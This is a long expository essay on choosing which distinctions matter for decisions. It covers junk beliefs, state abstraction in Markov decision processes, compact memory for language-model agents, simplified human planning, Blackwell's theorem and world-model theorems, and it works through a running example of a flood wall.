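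*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) discusses a stricter version by Jane Friedman. She counts a subject as *junk* for a person at a time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of that person's interests, and she holds that the person must not form beliefs about junk, however good the evidence. If she is right, what we should believe depends on our interests as well as our evidence.

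Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think the ban on junk beliefs forbids too much. Suppose you know that it will rain today, and that your neighbour takes an umbrella to work when it rains. On a walk, the question of whether she will take one today crosses your mind. You don't care about it, but the answer is plain, and it is hard to see what you would do wrong by accepting it. They think any fault lies in letting the question distract you. So they replace the ban with a milder principle, that we ought not to ask or consider junk questions. They mean this as a recommendation, so ignoring it would be a shortcoming in how you inquire but might not be a serious one.

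One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose somebody has hidden the directions to a large sum of money in a book of bird trivia, and you have to read the book carefully to find them. You will pick up facts about birds on the way, and there is nothing wrong with believing them. The only mistake would be to stop and wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

This fits the effort involved in tracking quite well. Most of the effort of learning the monument's parity goes into counting several hundred bricks. If a plaque on the wall gives the total as 492, the owner can conclude with almost no effort that it is even. Harman's worry still applies to what happens afterwards, though. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues note that storage may not be scarce, but that some memory researchers think limits on what we retrieve keep our thinking fast and accurate. The owner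 can believe that the total is even and still leave it out when estimating the chance of a flood, which is enough to avoid the problem of thin data.

Neither principle rules out curiosity. If the monument's owner would simply like to know how many bricks it has, then knowing serves an interest of hers, and Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that the question isn't junk. But they warn against defining "interest" so broadly that merely asking a question counts as having one. A rule against junk would then exclude no question that anyone asked.

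To tell real curiosity from idle asking, we can use the earlier test for terminal value and ask what she would give up just to know the count. Every truth may be worth knowing, even to people who feel no curiosity about it, but that value gives her sufficient reason to count only if it is greater than the trouble of counting.

### Putting curiosity into the calculation

If she does value the knowledge, it belongs in the utility function. Let *K*(*o*) be 1 for an outcome in which she knows the count and 0 for one in which she doesn't, and let *w* be what knowing is worth to her for its own sake. Her full utility function is

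$$U'(o) = U(o) + w\,K(o)$$

and learning the count is worth *w* on top of whatever it is worth as a guide to action. For the monument, where it guides no action, the total is *w*. If *w* is 3 and counting costs 2, she should count the bricks.

With the spare brick, learning the parity was worth 2 as a guide to action. The same curious owner also values knowing it for its own sake at 3, so learning it is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to her. If counting costs 4, it is worthwhile, though neither her curiosity nor her use for the brick would justify it alone.

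She should add *w* only if she would want to know the count even if it were useless to her. If she wants it only to decide about the brick, the 2 already includes that benefit, and adding *w* would count it twice. If a confident wrong answer would please her just as much as the right one, she values the feeling of having an answer, and she could get that from a neighbour's guess without spending an afternoon with a ladder.

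Some people would rather not know, and for them *w* is negative. If she enjoys the mystery of the wall and *w* is −3, learning the count when she has a spare brick is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she should refuse to hear it even for free.

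## Treating states as the same when the difference does not matter

Keeping a feature in the description lengthens the list of possible states, even if the feature isn't worth tracking. A *state abstraction* shortens the list by treating several states as one when choosing. Whether to merge states depends on what the agent should do in them, unlike whether to split outcomes, which depended on what the agent values. The owner has to decide how much two walls must have in common to count as the same.

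### Four walls

Suppose the wall could be in any of four conditions. As before, high water comes with probability 0.5, a flooded field costs 100, and reinforcing the wall costs 15 and always works. Cracks let in smaller floods too, so the field behind a cracked wall floods with probability 0.8 if the owner does nothing.

| Wall | Value of leaving it | Value of reinforcing it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
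| 13 courses | 0 | −15 | Leave |
| 12 courses | 0 | −15 | Leave |
| 11 courses | −50 | −15 | Reinforce |
| 11 courses, cracked | −80 | −15 | Reinforce |

If the owner also records parity, there are eight states. But an odd wall of 13 courses has the same two values as an even one, and the same is true for the other three conditions. The owner can merge each pair and return to four states without affecting any choice.

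Walls of 12 and 13 courses also have the same values, so merging by action values leaves three groups: high walls, sound low walls and cracked low walls. Merging by best action leaves only two, because the owner should reinforce both kinds of low wall.

At these prices the two groups work as well as the three. If the cost of reinforcing rises to 60, a sound low wall is worth −50 if left alone and −60 if reinforced, so the owner should leave it. A cracked low wall is worth −80 if left alone and −60 if reinforced, so the owner should still reinforce it. An owner who has put sound and cracked low walls in one group must treat them alike. Reinforcing both wastes 10 whenever the wall is sound, and leaving both loses 20 whenever it is cracked. An owner with three groups only has to replace −15 with −60 and compare again.

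### Five kinds of merging

The table covers a single season, but two walls with the same value this season can fare differently later. Suppose every wall loses a course each winter and the owner is planning for two seasons. A wall of 13 courses will hold in both seasons, but a wall of 12 will need reinforcing next year, so the owner can no longer treat them as the same.

Computer scientists describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*. The agent acts repeatedly, and its action in each state determines a reward and the probabilities of moving to other states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period counts compared with this one. The long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and choosing optimally ever after, is

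$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where *R* is the reward and *T* the probability of moving to state *s′*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise their 2006 scheme, which sorts ways of merging states into five kinds according to what the merged states must share. Each kind permits at least as much merging as the one before it.

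| Name | What merged states must share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The reward for every action, and the chance of moving into each group | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
| Q^π | The value of every action under every policy | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
| Q* | The value of every action if the agent chooses optimally afterwards | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
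| a* | The best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Estimates may never settle, but they recommend a best policy |
| π* | The best action | Can find a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

Small changes to the walls example show how the rules differ. Suppose one builder charges 15 on the day, another charges 15 next year, and the owner doesn't discount the future. The model rule keeps the two cases apart because their immediate rewards differ. The other four rules can merge them because each action the owner could take leads to the same total in both cases.

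In winter, the owner can only wait. If the owner will reinforce in spring, the two low walls are both worth −15, so the Q* rule merges them. But under a policy of never reinforcing, they are worth −50 and −80, so the Q^π rule keeps them apart. In spring, the Q* rule separates them too, because the value of leaving them alone differs. The a* rule still merges them, because reinforcing is the best action for both and is worth −15 in each case.

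The last step adds a rubble wall worth −80 if the owner leaves it as it is and −40 if the owner reinforces it. Only the π* rule groups it with the other low walls.

### Why the best action alone is not enough

An agent needs to know more than what to do in each state, because it must also choose between options that lead to different states. Suppose the owner must decide which of two fields to plant. One lies behind the sound low wall. The other lies behind the rubble wall, and its crop would earn 10 more. Planting the first field is worth −15 and planting the second is worth 10 − 40 = −30, so the owner should plant the first. But an owner who has merged the two walls into one state, "wall needs reinforcing", assigns them the same value. This owner still does the right thing to each wall on reaching it, but plants the second field for the extra 10 and ends up 15 worse off.

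*Planning* here means computing a policy from known rewards and probabilities. In *Q-learning* the agent doesn't know these and keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. States in the same group share these estimates.

Under the a* rule, the estimates may never settle, as with the low walls. Each time the agent leaves a sound low wall as it is, it moves the shared estimate for leaving towards −50, and each time it leaves a cracked one, it moves the estimate towards −80. If the mix of walls depends on what the agent does, the estimate may keep drifting. But it stays between −50 and −80, well below the −15 for reinforcing, so the recommendation to reinforce is right throughout. Walsh and colleagues note that the estimates do settle if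 the agent doesn't change how it behaves while it learns.

They also describe a small grid where the last three rules keep different features. The agent has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action advances the counter and always carries a penalty of 1. Another changes the colour and carries a penalty that depends on the colour. The Q* rule keeps both coordinates and the colour, because the colour affects the value of changing it. The a* rule drops the colour, because changing it is never the best action. The π* rule keeps only the horizontal position, and planning with that alone gives a worse policy. All three drop the counter, because it doesn't affect the value of any action.

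To sort states by Q*, a* or π*, the agent must already know the best actions or their values, and by then it has little left to simplify. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) requires a good abstraction to permit near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce planning or learning time. Merging states after solving the whole problem fails the second requirement and probably the third. Walsh and colleagues accept the extra computation when the agent can reuse the results on many similar problems. Their method solves a sample of problems, keeps every feature that mattered in at least one, and ignores the rest in new problems. They warn that the chosen features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual.

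### Merging states that are nearly alike

Two real walls almost never have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allowed an agent to merge states if, for every action, their Q* values differ by at most ε. They proved that a policy that is best for the merged problem loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

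in the original one, from any starting state.

The proof first bounds the error in the merged values. Merging introduces an error of up to ε at each time step, and later errors carry back into earlier values, discounted by γ per step, so the merged values are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The agent then picks the action with the highest merged value. That value may be too high by this amount, and the value of the truly best action too low by the same amount, so one choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may make such a mistake at every time step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

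For a single season, γ is 0 and the bound is 2ε. The two low walls differ by 30 in the value of leaving and not at all in the value of reinforcing, so ε is 30 and the owner can't lose more than 60 by merging them. The actual loss is 0 when reinforcing costs 15, and 10 or 20 when it costs 60. The bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on how far the values differ, not on whether the difference changes the choice.

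The bound can become useless when the distant future counts heavily. Suppose γ is 0.9 and old mortar lowers the long-run value of leaving a high wall by 1. Merging walls with old and new mortar then costs at most 200. That is a lot compared with a repair bill of 15. But if each season can cost anything from 0 to 80, the worst possible total is 800, so the bound still rules out losses between 200 and 800. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 20,000 and the worst possible total is only 8,000. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the owner merges only walls whose values differ by less than 0.4.

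An owner who doesn't know the long-run values could instead merge walls with similar rewards and transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues give a much weaker bound for this method. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and there are eight states, the bound is 14,600ε, compared with 200ε for merging by long-run value. The owner doesn't have to solve the problem first, but needs the walls to match far more closely for the same guarantee.

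Approximate merging, unlike exact merging, can group states that differ widely if each is close to the next. Suppose thirty-one walls stand in order, each worth 1 less than the one before if the owner leaves it. Neighbouring walls nearly match, but the first and last differ by 30. An owner who kept adding the next wall to the group would end up merging all of them. The bound requires every pair in a group to be within ε, not just neighbours.

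### Two earlier tests

Similar ideas appeared well before these bounds. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (Horvitz and Klein, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s that went online in 2013, described a program called TUBA that grouped states by utility. For each action, TUBA found the difference between the action's highest and lowest utility within a group. The largest of these differences was the most the agent could misjudge an action's utility if it treated the group's states as the same.

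TUBA started with every state in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups. Horvitz and Klein usually preferred to measure the distance between two groups by the pair of members furthest apart, which prevents the drift along a row of walls. On the four walls, with distance measured by the largest gap, this method merges the two high walls at a distance of 0, the two low walls at 30, and the two resulting groups at 80. An owner willing to misjudge utilities by up to 40 would stop with two groups.

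Their main example is an imaginary robot that looks for rubbish in a computer science department. It may be in a hallway, closet, restroom, stairwell, classroom or office. It can recharge while scanning the area, wander about recording where the rubbish is, gather it, or beep to ask people for help. Its designers score each action in each place for how well it collects rubbish and how little it disturbs people. The designers want to know which places the robot must tell apart, because each distinction requires better sensors.

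At first they give collecting a weight of 0.9 and quietness a weight of 0.1. Beeping collects equally well in a hallway and in a classroom, with a score of 0.8, but the scores for quietness are 0.8 and 0.1. The overall utilities are

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

which are close, and the designers end up treating hallways, classrooms and offices as one kind of place. The robot then disrupts classes and meetings, and the department complains. The designers swap the weights, which leaves beeping in a hallway at 0.80 but lowers beeping in a classroom to 0.17. TUBA now puts classrooms with offices and restrooms, hallways with stairwells, and closets on their own. The building is the same as before, but the designers need different sensors because they want something different from the robot.

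Finton (2018), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, a paper that first appeared online in 2004, pointed out that an agent can be badly wrong about the value of an action without harm if it would never take that action. Both Horvitz and Klein's gap and Abel's ε count such errors. Finton's test ignores them. It lets an agent merge two states if they pass three checks:

- the same actions come within ε of the best in both states;
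- the values of the two states, each taken from its best action, differ by no more than a smaller amount δ;
- the same actions come within δ of the best in both states. (If δ is more than half of ε, the best actions must be exactly the same.)

The first and third checks protect the agent's choice in the state, and the second protects earlier choices about whether to go there, such as which field to plant. The test is close to an approximate version of the a* rule.

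With ε = 5 and δ = 2, the two low walls pass the test when reinforcing costs 15, even though the values of leaving them as they are differ by 30. They fail when reinforcing costs 60, because leaving is then best for one wall and reinforcing is best for the other.

Low walls also fail the checks when reinforcing costs 52, because an owner who has merged them acts on average values. Leaving a sound low wall is worth −50 and reinforcing it −52, so reinforcing every low wall would waste only 2 on each sound one. But if fewer than one low wall in fifteen has cracks, leaving looks better on average, and the owner loses 28 whenever the wall turns out to be cracked. Finton offers the checks as sufficient for safe merging and leaves open which conditions are necessary.

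The agent doesn't need to know the true values in advance. Finton built the test into a learning program that records states where its actions had surprising results. At the end of a trial, the program returns to these states, tries the actions again and separates any state that no longer belongs with its group. Because the program learns the values and the groups together, errors in one can cause errors in the other, and early decisions to merge states are provisional.

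### Choosing features for a learning agent

To understand what a trained program is doing, people sometimes make it base its actions on a short list of yes-or-no features, such as "the ball is moving left". They usually pick the list by hand. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a way to automate this. For every pair of states, the method finds the largest difference in value for any one action. It then looks for a list of limited length that minimizes the sum of these differences over pairs of states with identical listed features.

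In the wall example, including parity gives eight states, and the owner may keep one feature. Keeping "at least twelve courses" leaves four pairs of states that differ by 30, a total of 120. Keeping "cracked" leaves a total of 400, because it mixes high walls with sound low ones, and keeping "odd" leaves 580. The owner should therefore keep height. If there is room for a second feature, the owner should add cracks, which reduces the total to 0.

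In one of Raman and colleagues' own examples, parity is the useful feature, which reverses its usual role. An agent moves around a ring of four numbered squares and earns 1 for each turn it spends on an odd square. If it can tell only whether its square is even, it stays on odd squares and moves off even ones, for an average value of 9.5. If it can tell only whether the number is divisible by three, it can't distinguish square 1 from squares 2 and 4, so it leaves square 1 when it should stay, and the average drops to 9.1.

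Raman and colleagues tested the method on four simple games and control tasks and on a simulation of blood sugar in diabetes, with six training runs for each setting. The method could choose a quarter of the available features (three of twelve in CartPole, a standard balancing task). They compared it with random selection and two simpler rules. When the program received the true value of each feature, the method beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the blood sugar simulation, 28% in MiniGrid (a maze with a key and a door) and 5% in a boxing game. It did poorly in Pong. When the program had to estimate the features from images, the method or a variant designed for noisy features was the best or close to it in all four tasks tested.

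They also applied it to a collection of bird photographs with 312 features, 112 of which earlier researchers had picked by hand. The method picked the same 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of the same performance. This is weak evidence for selecting by relevance to decisions, because a much simpler rule, picking the features that vary most, chose the same ones.

The theory behind the method also doesn't fully cover the version that was tested. Raman and colleagues prove that one version finds the list with the smallest possible worst-case difference, and they combine this with Abel's bound on the loss. In the experiments, however, they dropped a constraint that the proof relies on, because it was too pessimistic, and added a requirement about separating states with different best actions. The method also needs estimates of action values, which come from a program that has already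 learned the task. That suits someone who wants to explain an existing program, but it doesn't help an agent starting from nothing.

### What a language-model agent needs to remember

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads text about its situation and chooses the next action. At each step, it usually rereads everything that has happened so far. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this history the agent needs. They replaced it with a short record, which a small program updates after each step using the old record, the last action and the new observation. The agent never sees the full history again, so it loses any information the program doesn't record.

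They required less of the record than any of the five kinds of merging does. An agent with the short record may act differently from one with the full history, as long as it succeeds about as often. This suits tasks that can be done in many ways. For example, if the agent has to put a clean cup on a shelf, it doesn't matter which cupboard it searches first.

To find the updating programs, they ran a search in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, proposed programs, combined good ones and repaired failures. A program was acceptable if the agent using it kept at least 90% of the success it had with the full history, and read less text than it did with a simple starting program. They ran a separate search for each of ten families of tasks, six about household chores and four about science experiments, and then tested the resulting programs on new tasks from the same family. GPT-5.6 Luna also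 acted as the agent. The amounts of text below are in *tokens*, the short pieces that a language model divides text into.

| Family of tasks | Success, full history | Success, short record | Tokens per step, full history | Tokens per step, short record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 100% | 96% | 281 | 82 |
| Heat an object and place it | 74% | 85% | 555 | 172 |
| Place two objects | 90% | 86% | 430 | 402 |
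| Classification | 50% | 44% | 395 | 169 |
| Forces | 42% | 75% | 394 | 412 |

The differences in success are mostly too small to interpret. The heating family had 27 test tasks, so the rise from 74% to 85% comes from three of them. The forces family had only 12, and the agent with the full history scored from 42% to 92% on different runs. The short record raised success by an average of 1.7 percentage points over three runs of all ten families, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 5.3. So the short record probably reduced success little or not at all, and in most families the agent read about half as much text or less.

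The record for picking up and placing an object holds the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target's location, what the agent is carrying and which stage of the task it has reached. It omits the rest of the room. The search saved the least on two families of tasks, one about placing two objects and the other about forces, where it found little better than a list of recent events. Either those tasks need more memory or the search missed a shorter record. Chittepu and colleagues don't claim that any of their records is the shortest possible.

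They also hid parts of the record from the agent to see whether it used them. Seven of the eight parts they tested mattered, and success fell by up to 36.1 percentage points. In another comparison, the agent did 10 points better with the short record than with the same amount of recent history. Both results suggest that the agent benefited from the record's contents, not just from having less to read.

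### Whether people leave out what doesn't affect their plans

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied whether people simplify a problem before they start to solve it. Their model supposes that a person planning a route keeps only some of the obstacles in mind. The person makes a plan as if the others weren't there, and then has to carry it out among all of them. For a set *c* of obstacles kept in mind, the value of the simplified picture is

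$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where *U*(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze and *C*(*c*) is the number of obstacles in the set. The second term is a price of attention, much as in Gabaix's model.

Suppose a planner receives a penalty of 1 for each step it takes and 1 for each obstacle it keeps in mind. If an obstacle blocks a corridor that looks like the shortest route, and overlooking it would add six steps, keeping it in mind is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Keeping track of an obstacle in a corner that no sensible route goes near is worth −1, so the planner should ignore it.

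In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven visible obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with the model's probability that a person would keep the obstacle in mind. People were usually more aware of obstacles to which the model gave a higher probability, and a rise of one standard deviation in that probability went with a rise of 0.133 in awareness. When Ho and colleagues split the 84 obstacles at the midpoint of each scale, the two divisions agreed more often than chance would explain (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶).

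This doesn't yet show that planning caused the difference, since people may remember an obstacle because they moved past it. To test this, Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles once people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route beforehand, and the effect was 0.115. They also asked about awareness after people had planned but before they moved. The effect was then 0.106, which memories of moving through the maze can't explain.

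People's ratings of their own awareness may also be unreliable, so Ho and colleagues used a new set of mazes, designed to test predictions distinctive to the model. They showed people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which one had been in the maze. People were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the model included. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, also describes process tracing, which follows people's attention as they work, and reports that all the measures supported the model.

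The possibility that some obstacles simply catch the eye is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues ran further controls for perception, but later work suggests that an obstacle's surroundings affect whether people notice it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Castanheira and colleagues analysed one new maze experiment and two existing datasets. In some versions the maze stayed on the screen while people moved through it, and in others it disappeared first. Afterwards, people reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. This depended partly on what was next to the obstacle, so people may notice an irrelevant obstacle because it stands beside a relevant one.

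The strength of this effect varied from person to person. The effect suggests that people can't always select obstacles one at a time, although the model of Ho and colleagues assumes they can. It is still compatible with the idea that people simplify. Someone who attends to a region of the maze takes in the irrelevant obstacles there with little extra effort, so counting obstacles may be the wrong way to measure the effort.

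Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good simplification. As with Gabaix's agent, deciding what to ignore seems to take the effort that ignoring it should save. Attending to nearby things might be a rough way round this problem. A person could look along a likely route, notice what is close to it, and plan with that. The wall's owner could likewise inspect the stretch where water got in last time, and would then see the colour of the bricks there as well as the cracks.

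## Choosing distinctions for several aims or aims not yet known

An owner with one fixed aim can treat walls as the same if their differences don't affect that aim. But a surveyor who reports on a wall may not know who will read the report, and a distinction that is useless to one reader may be the only one another needs. One reader may be afraid of floods, another may have bet on whether the number of bricks is odd or even, and a third may want to build a copy of the wall across the river.

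### Three readers and four walls

Suppose the wall is equally likely to be any of the four below. The builder's merchant sells bricks in cartloads of 470.

| Wall | Courses | Bricks | Owner should | Winning bet | Cartloads for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 448 | Reinforce | Even | 1 |
| B | 11 | 475 | Reinforce | Odd | 2 |
| C | 12 | 467 | Leave | Odd | 1 |
| D | 12 | 500 | Leave | Even | 2 |

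(Wall B has more bricks than wall C, although it is lower, because its builders used a lot of half-bricks.)

Each of the three readers has two options and gets 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. Without a report, each is right half the time. If the report names the wall, all three are always right.

Suppose the report can be only one of two words, so the surveyor has to sort the walls into two groups. The owner wants A and B in one group and C and D in the other. The person betting on parity wants A with D and B with C, and the builder wants A with C and B with D. Each of them gets 1 from the grouping they want and ½ from either of the others. A report of the height is useless to the bettor and the builder, because each height group mixes an odd wall with an even one, and a wall that needs one cart with a wall that needs two.

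### When one report is better for everybody

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes two ways to rank sources of information. We can fix one decision and work out what each source is worth for it, as the owner did with the parity reading, or we can look for a ranking that holds for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell found the conditions for the second kind in the early 1950s.

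One partition *refines* another if it never puts together two states that the other keeps apart. For partitions, Blackwell's theorem comes to this:

$$P \text{ refines } Q \iff P \text{ is at least as good as } Q \text{ for every decision problem}$$

A finer partition is never worse, because a reader can ignore the extra detail and act as they would have with the coarser report. For example, a report that distinguishes A, B and "C or D" refines the report of height. The owner still gets 1 from it, while the bettor and the builder go up from ½ to ¾.

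To prove the other direction, suppose *P* doesn't refine *Q*. Then *P* groups together at least two walls that *Q* separates. Someone who wins a prize for naming the wall's group in *Q* would prefer *Q*, because she always wins with it, whereas *P* sometimes forces her to give the same answer for two walls that need different answers. If *P* is height and *Q* is parity, this person is our bettor.

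*Natural Abstraction*, a forum post, points out that no partition is therefore better for everyone than another with the same number of groups. Only the complete list of states is at least as good for everyone as every alternative.

A report can also carry more information and still be worse for someone. Suppose it distinguishes B, D and "A or C". This removes 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the wall, while reporting height removes only 1 bit. But A is low and C is high, so "A or C" doesn't tell the owner the height, and the owner is now right only three-quarters of the time.

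Blackwell's full theorem also covers unreliable reports. A report is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other one by adding random errors, without looking at the wall again. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three equivalent conditions:

- the second report is a garbling of the first;
- a reader of the first report can carry out every strategy that is open to a reader of the second;
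- every reader likes the first at least as much as the second, whatever the reader's prior beliefs and losses.

Earlier proofs dealt with experiments that have a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Green and Stokey note that when reports include randomness, refining a report still makes it at least as informative, but a report can be at least as informative as another without refining it. Suppose one surveyor reports a wall's height, and another reports the height and the result of a coin toss. The second surveyor sorts the possibilities into more groups, but the two reports are equally useful to anyone who cares only about the wall.

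The theorem assumes that readers know the probabilities and can use extra detail without extra effort. An owner who estimates the probabilities from old records still has the problem of too little data.

### Writing for a reader nobody has met

Suppose the surveyor may use only two words and thinks each of the three readers equally likely. Reporting height gives the owner 1 and the other two ½ each, so the expected value is ⅔. The surveyor can do better by reporting only whether the wall is A. If it is, every reader knows what to do. If it isn't, two of the three remaining walls are high, two are odd and two need a second cart, so each reader can go with the majority. Overall, each reader is right three-quarters of the time, so the expected value is ¾.

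None of the three would have chosen this report alone, but it is the best two-word report for an unknown reader. If the owner becomes more likely to be the reader, this changes. When that probability is *q*, reporting the height is worth

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

which is more than ¾ once *q* is above one half.

*Natural Abstraction* studies when agents with different utility functions would choose the same report. In its model, an agent sees the state of the world, writes itself a report using a limited number of signals, and later acts on the report alone. If the agents could have any utility function, Blackwell's theorem describes the only preferences they are sure to share. They agree about more only if they have something else in common.

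Different aims may all concern the same part of the world. Suppose several farmers observe the wall and care only about the field, though in different ways. They can all merge observations that leave them with the same probabilities for the field. If they have enough signals to keep every other distinction, the same partition suits them all. With fewer signals, they disagree again about which distinctions to keep. For instance, if the field can end up dry, damp or flooded, one farmer may need to tell dry from damp while another needs to tell damp from flooded.

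Agents can agree even with few signals if their actions lead to the same set of outcomes. One of the post's examples works like a storeroom with two locks. The first has four possible codes, and the right one opens it 99% of the time. The second has five, and the right one always opens it. An agent that opens either lock can take whatever it wants most from the room.

An agent with four signals should record the code of the first lock, which gets it in 99% of the time. Four signals can't separate all five codes of the second lock, so an agent relying on that lock would get in only 80% of the time if the codes are equally likely. With five signals, the agent should record the second code and always get in. These choices are best whatever the agent wants from the room, so all agents with the same number of signals should record the same code. But the agent with five signals records none of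 the information that the agent with four does, even though its memory is only slightly larger.

The post's author also tried replacing "better for every utility function" with "better for most". This comparison can be circular, because most utility functions may favour report A over B, B over C, and C over A. The author therefore compared average values, using probability distributions over utility functions that treat some outcomes as interchangeable. If one report lets an agent achieve everything another does, perhaps after swapping interchangeable outcomes, its average value is at least as high. An agent that doesn't yet know its aims therefore has some reason to keep the information that lets it achieve more outcomes. The author connects this to existing results about power-seeking, according to which many different goals favour having more options.

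These results show only that most agents prefer some reports to others, which the author calls obvious. They don't show that agents will settle on a small number of reports. The model also treats each state as a single unstructured item and leaves out the effort of working out what to write.

### What an agent that is good at many goals must know

We can also ask what information an agent must have if it already succeeds at many things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, such an agent must have learned how its environment behaves.

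By a *world model* they mean an estimate of the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action. Their goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. They count an agent as competent if its chance of achieving every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can see what the agent chooses for each goal can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

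$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose we want to know the probability *P* that a new course of bricks survives its first frost. We ask an agent to choose between two goals: that at most *k* of the next *n* new courses survive, or that more than *k* do. A competent agent picks the more likely goal unless the two are about equally likely. We vary *k* to find where the agent switches goals, which is near *nP*. We can then divide by *n* to estimate *P* roughly, without having observed any frosts.

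If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. With goals of 10,001 steps it is at most about 0.0075. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to succeed at longer goals.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. A valley where one flood can destroy a wall for good violates the second assumption, because the agent can't get back to a state where the wall is standing. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, since such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

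Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem gives, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The researchers caution that the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

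The set of all goals includes "make the number of bricks even", so an agent competent at every goal must know how its actions change parity, while one competent only at keeping fields dry doesn't need to. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that the only distinctions an agent must keep to succeed on a set of tests are those the tests depend on.

Nayebi's tests are bets on what will happen. Suppose the owner remembers two patterns of rain as the same, although the chance of a flood is 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the patterns are equally common, an owner who could tell them apart would win 80% of bets on the flood. This owner wins only 50%, whichever way they bet, which is 37.5% less than the achievable rate. An owner whose loss is much smaller than that must be distinguishing the two patterns.

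Nayebi also shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither keeps a distinction that the tests don't need, they must sort past events into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. The second condition matters because an agent with memory to spare could track parity as well and still pass every test.

In practice, no agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses based only on its goal and the present state will fall below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its model of that transition must be accurate, but the model may be completely wrong about other transitions. According to *An Introduction to World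 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model likewise needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends their theorem to such agents, and to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The extended theorem applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true states and an agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent needs the probabilities only to decide which goal to attempt, so it can succeed at some goals by knowing how a feature behaves, without observing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart wouldn't need to know how the world works.

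### Whether our purposes or the world set the boundaries

The two-word reports are small systems of categories, and the readers disagreed about them because they wanted different things. The essayist Scott Alexander has argued that people may draw the boundaries of a category to suit their purposes. On this view, ancient sailors who wanted a word for finned sea animals made no mistake if they counted dolphins as fish.

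Zack Davis, another writer on rationality, replied that this gives purposes too large a role. He accepts that our values may determine which features we attend to, but argues that once we have chosen the features, the world determines which things are alike in them. Dolphins resemble fish in habitat and shape, and other mammals in ancestry and reproduction. A sailor who groups dolphins with fish can correctly predict that a dolphin will have fins, but will be wrong if he also predicts that it lays eggs.

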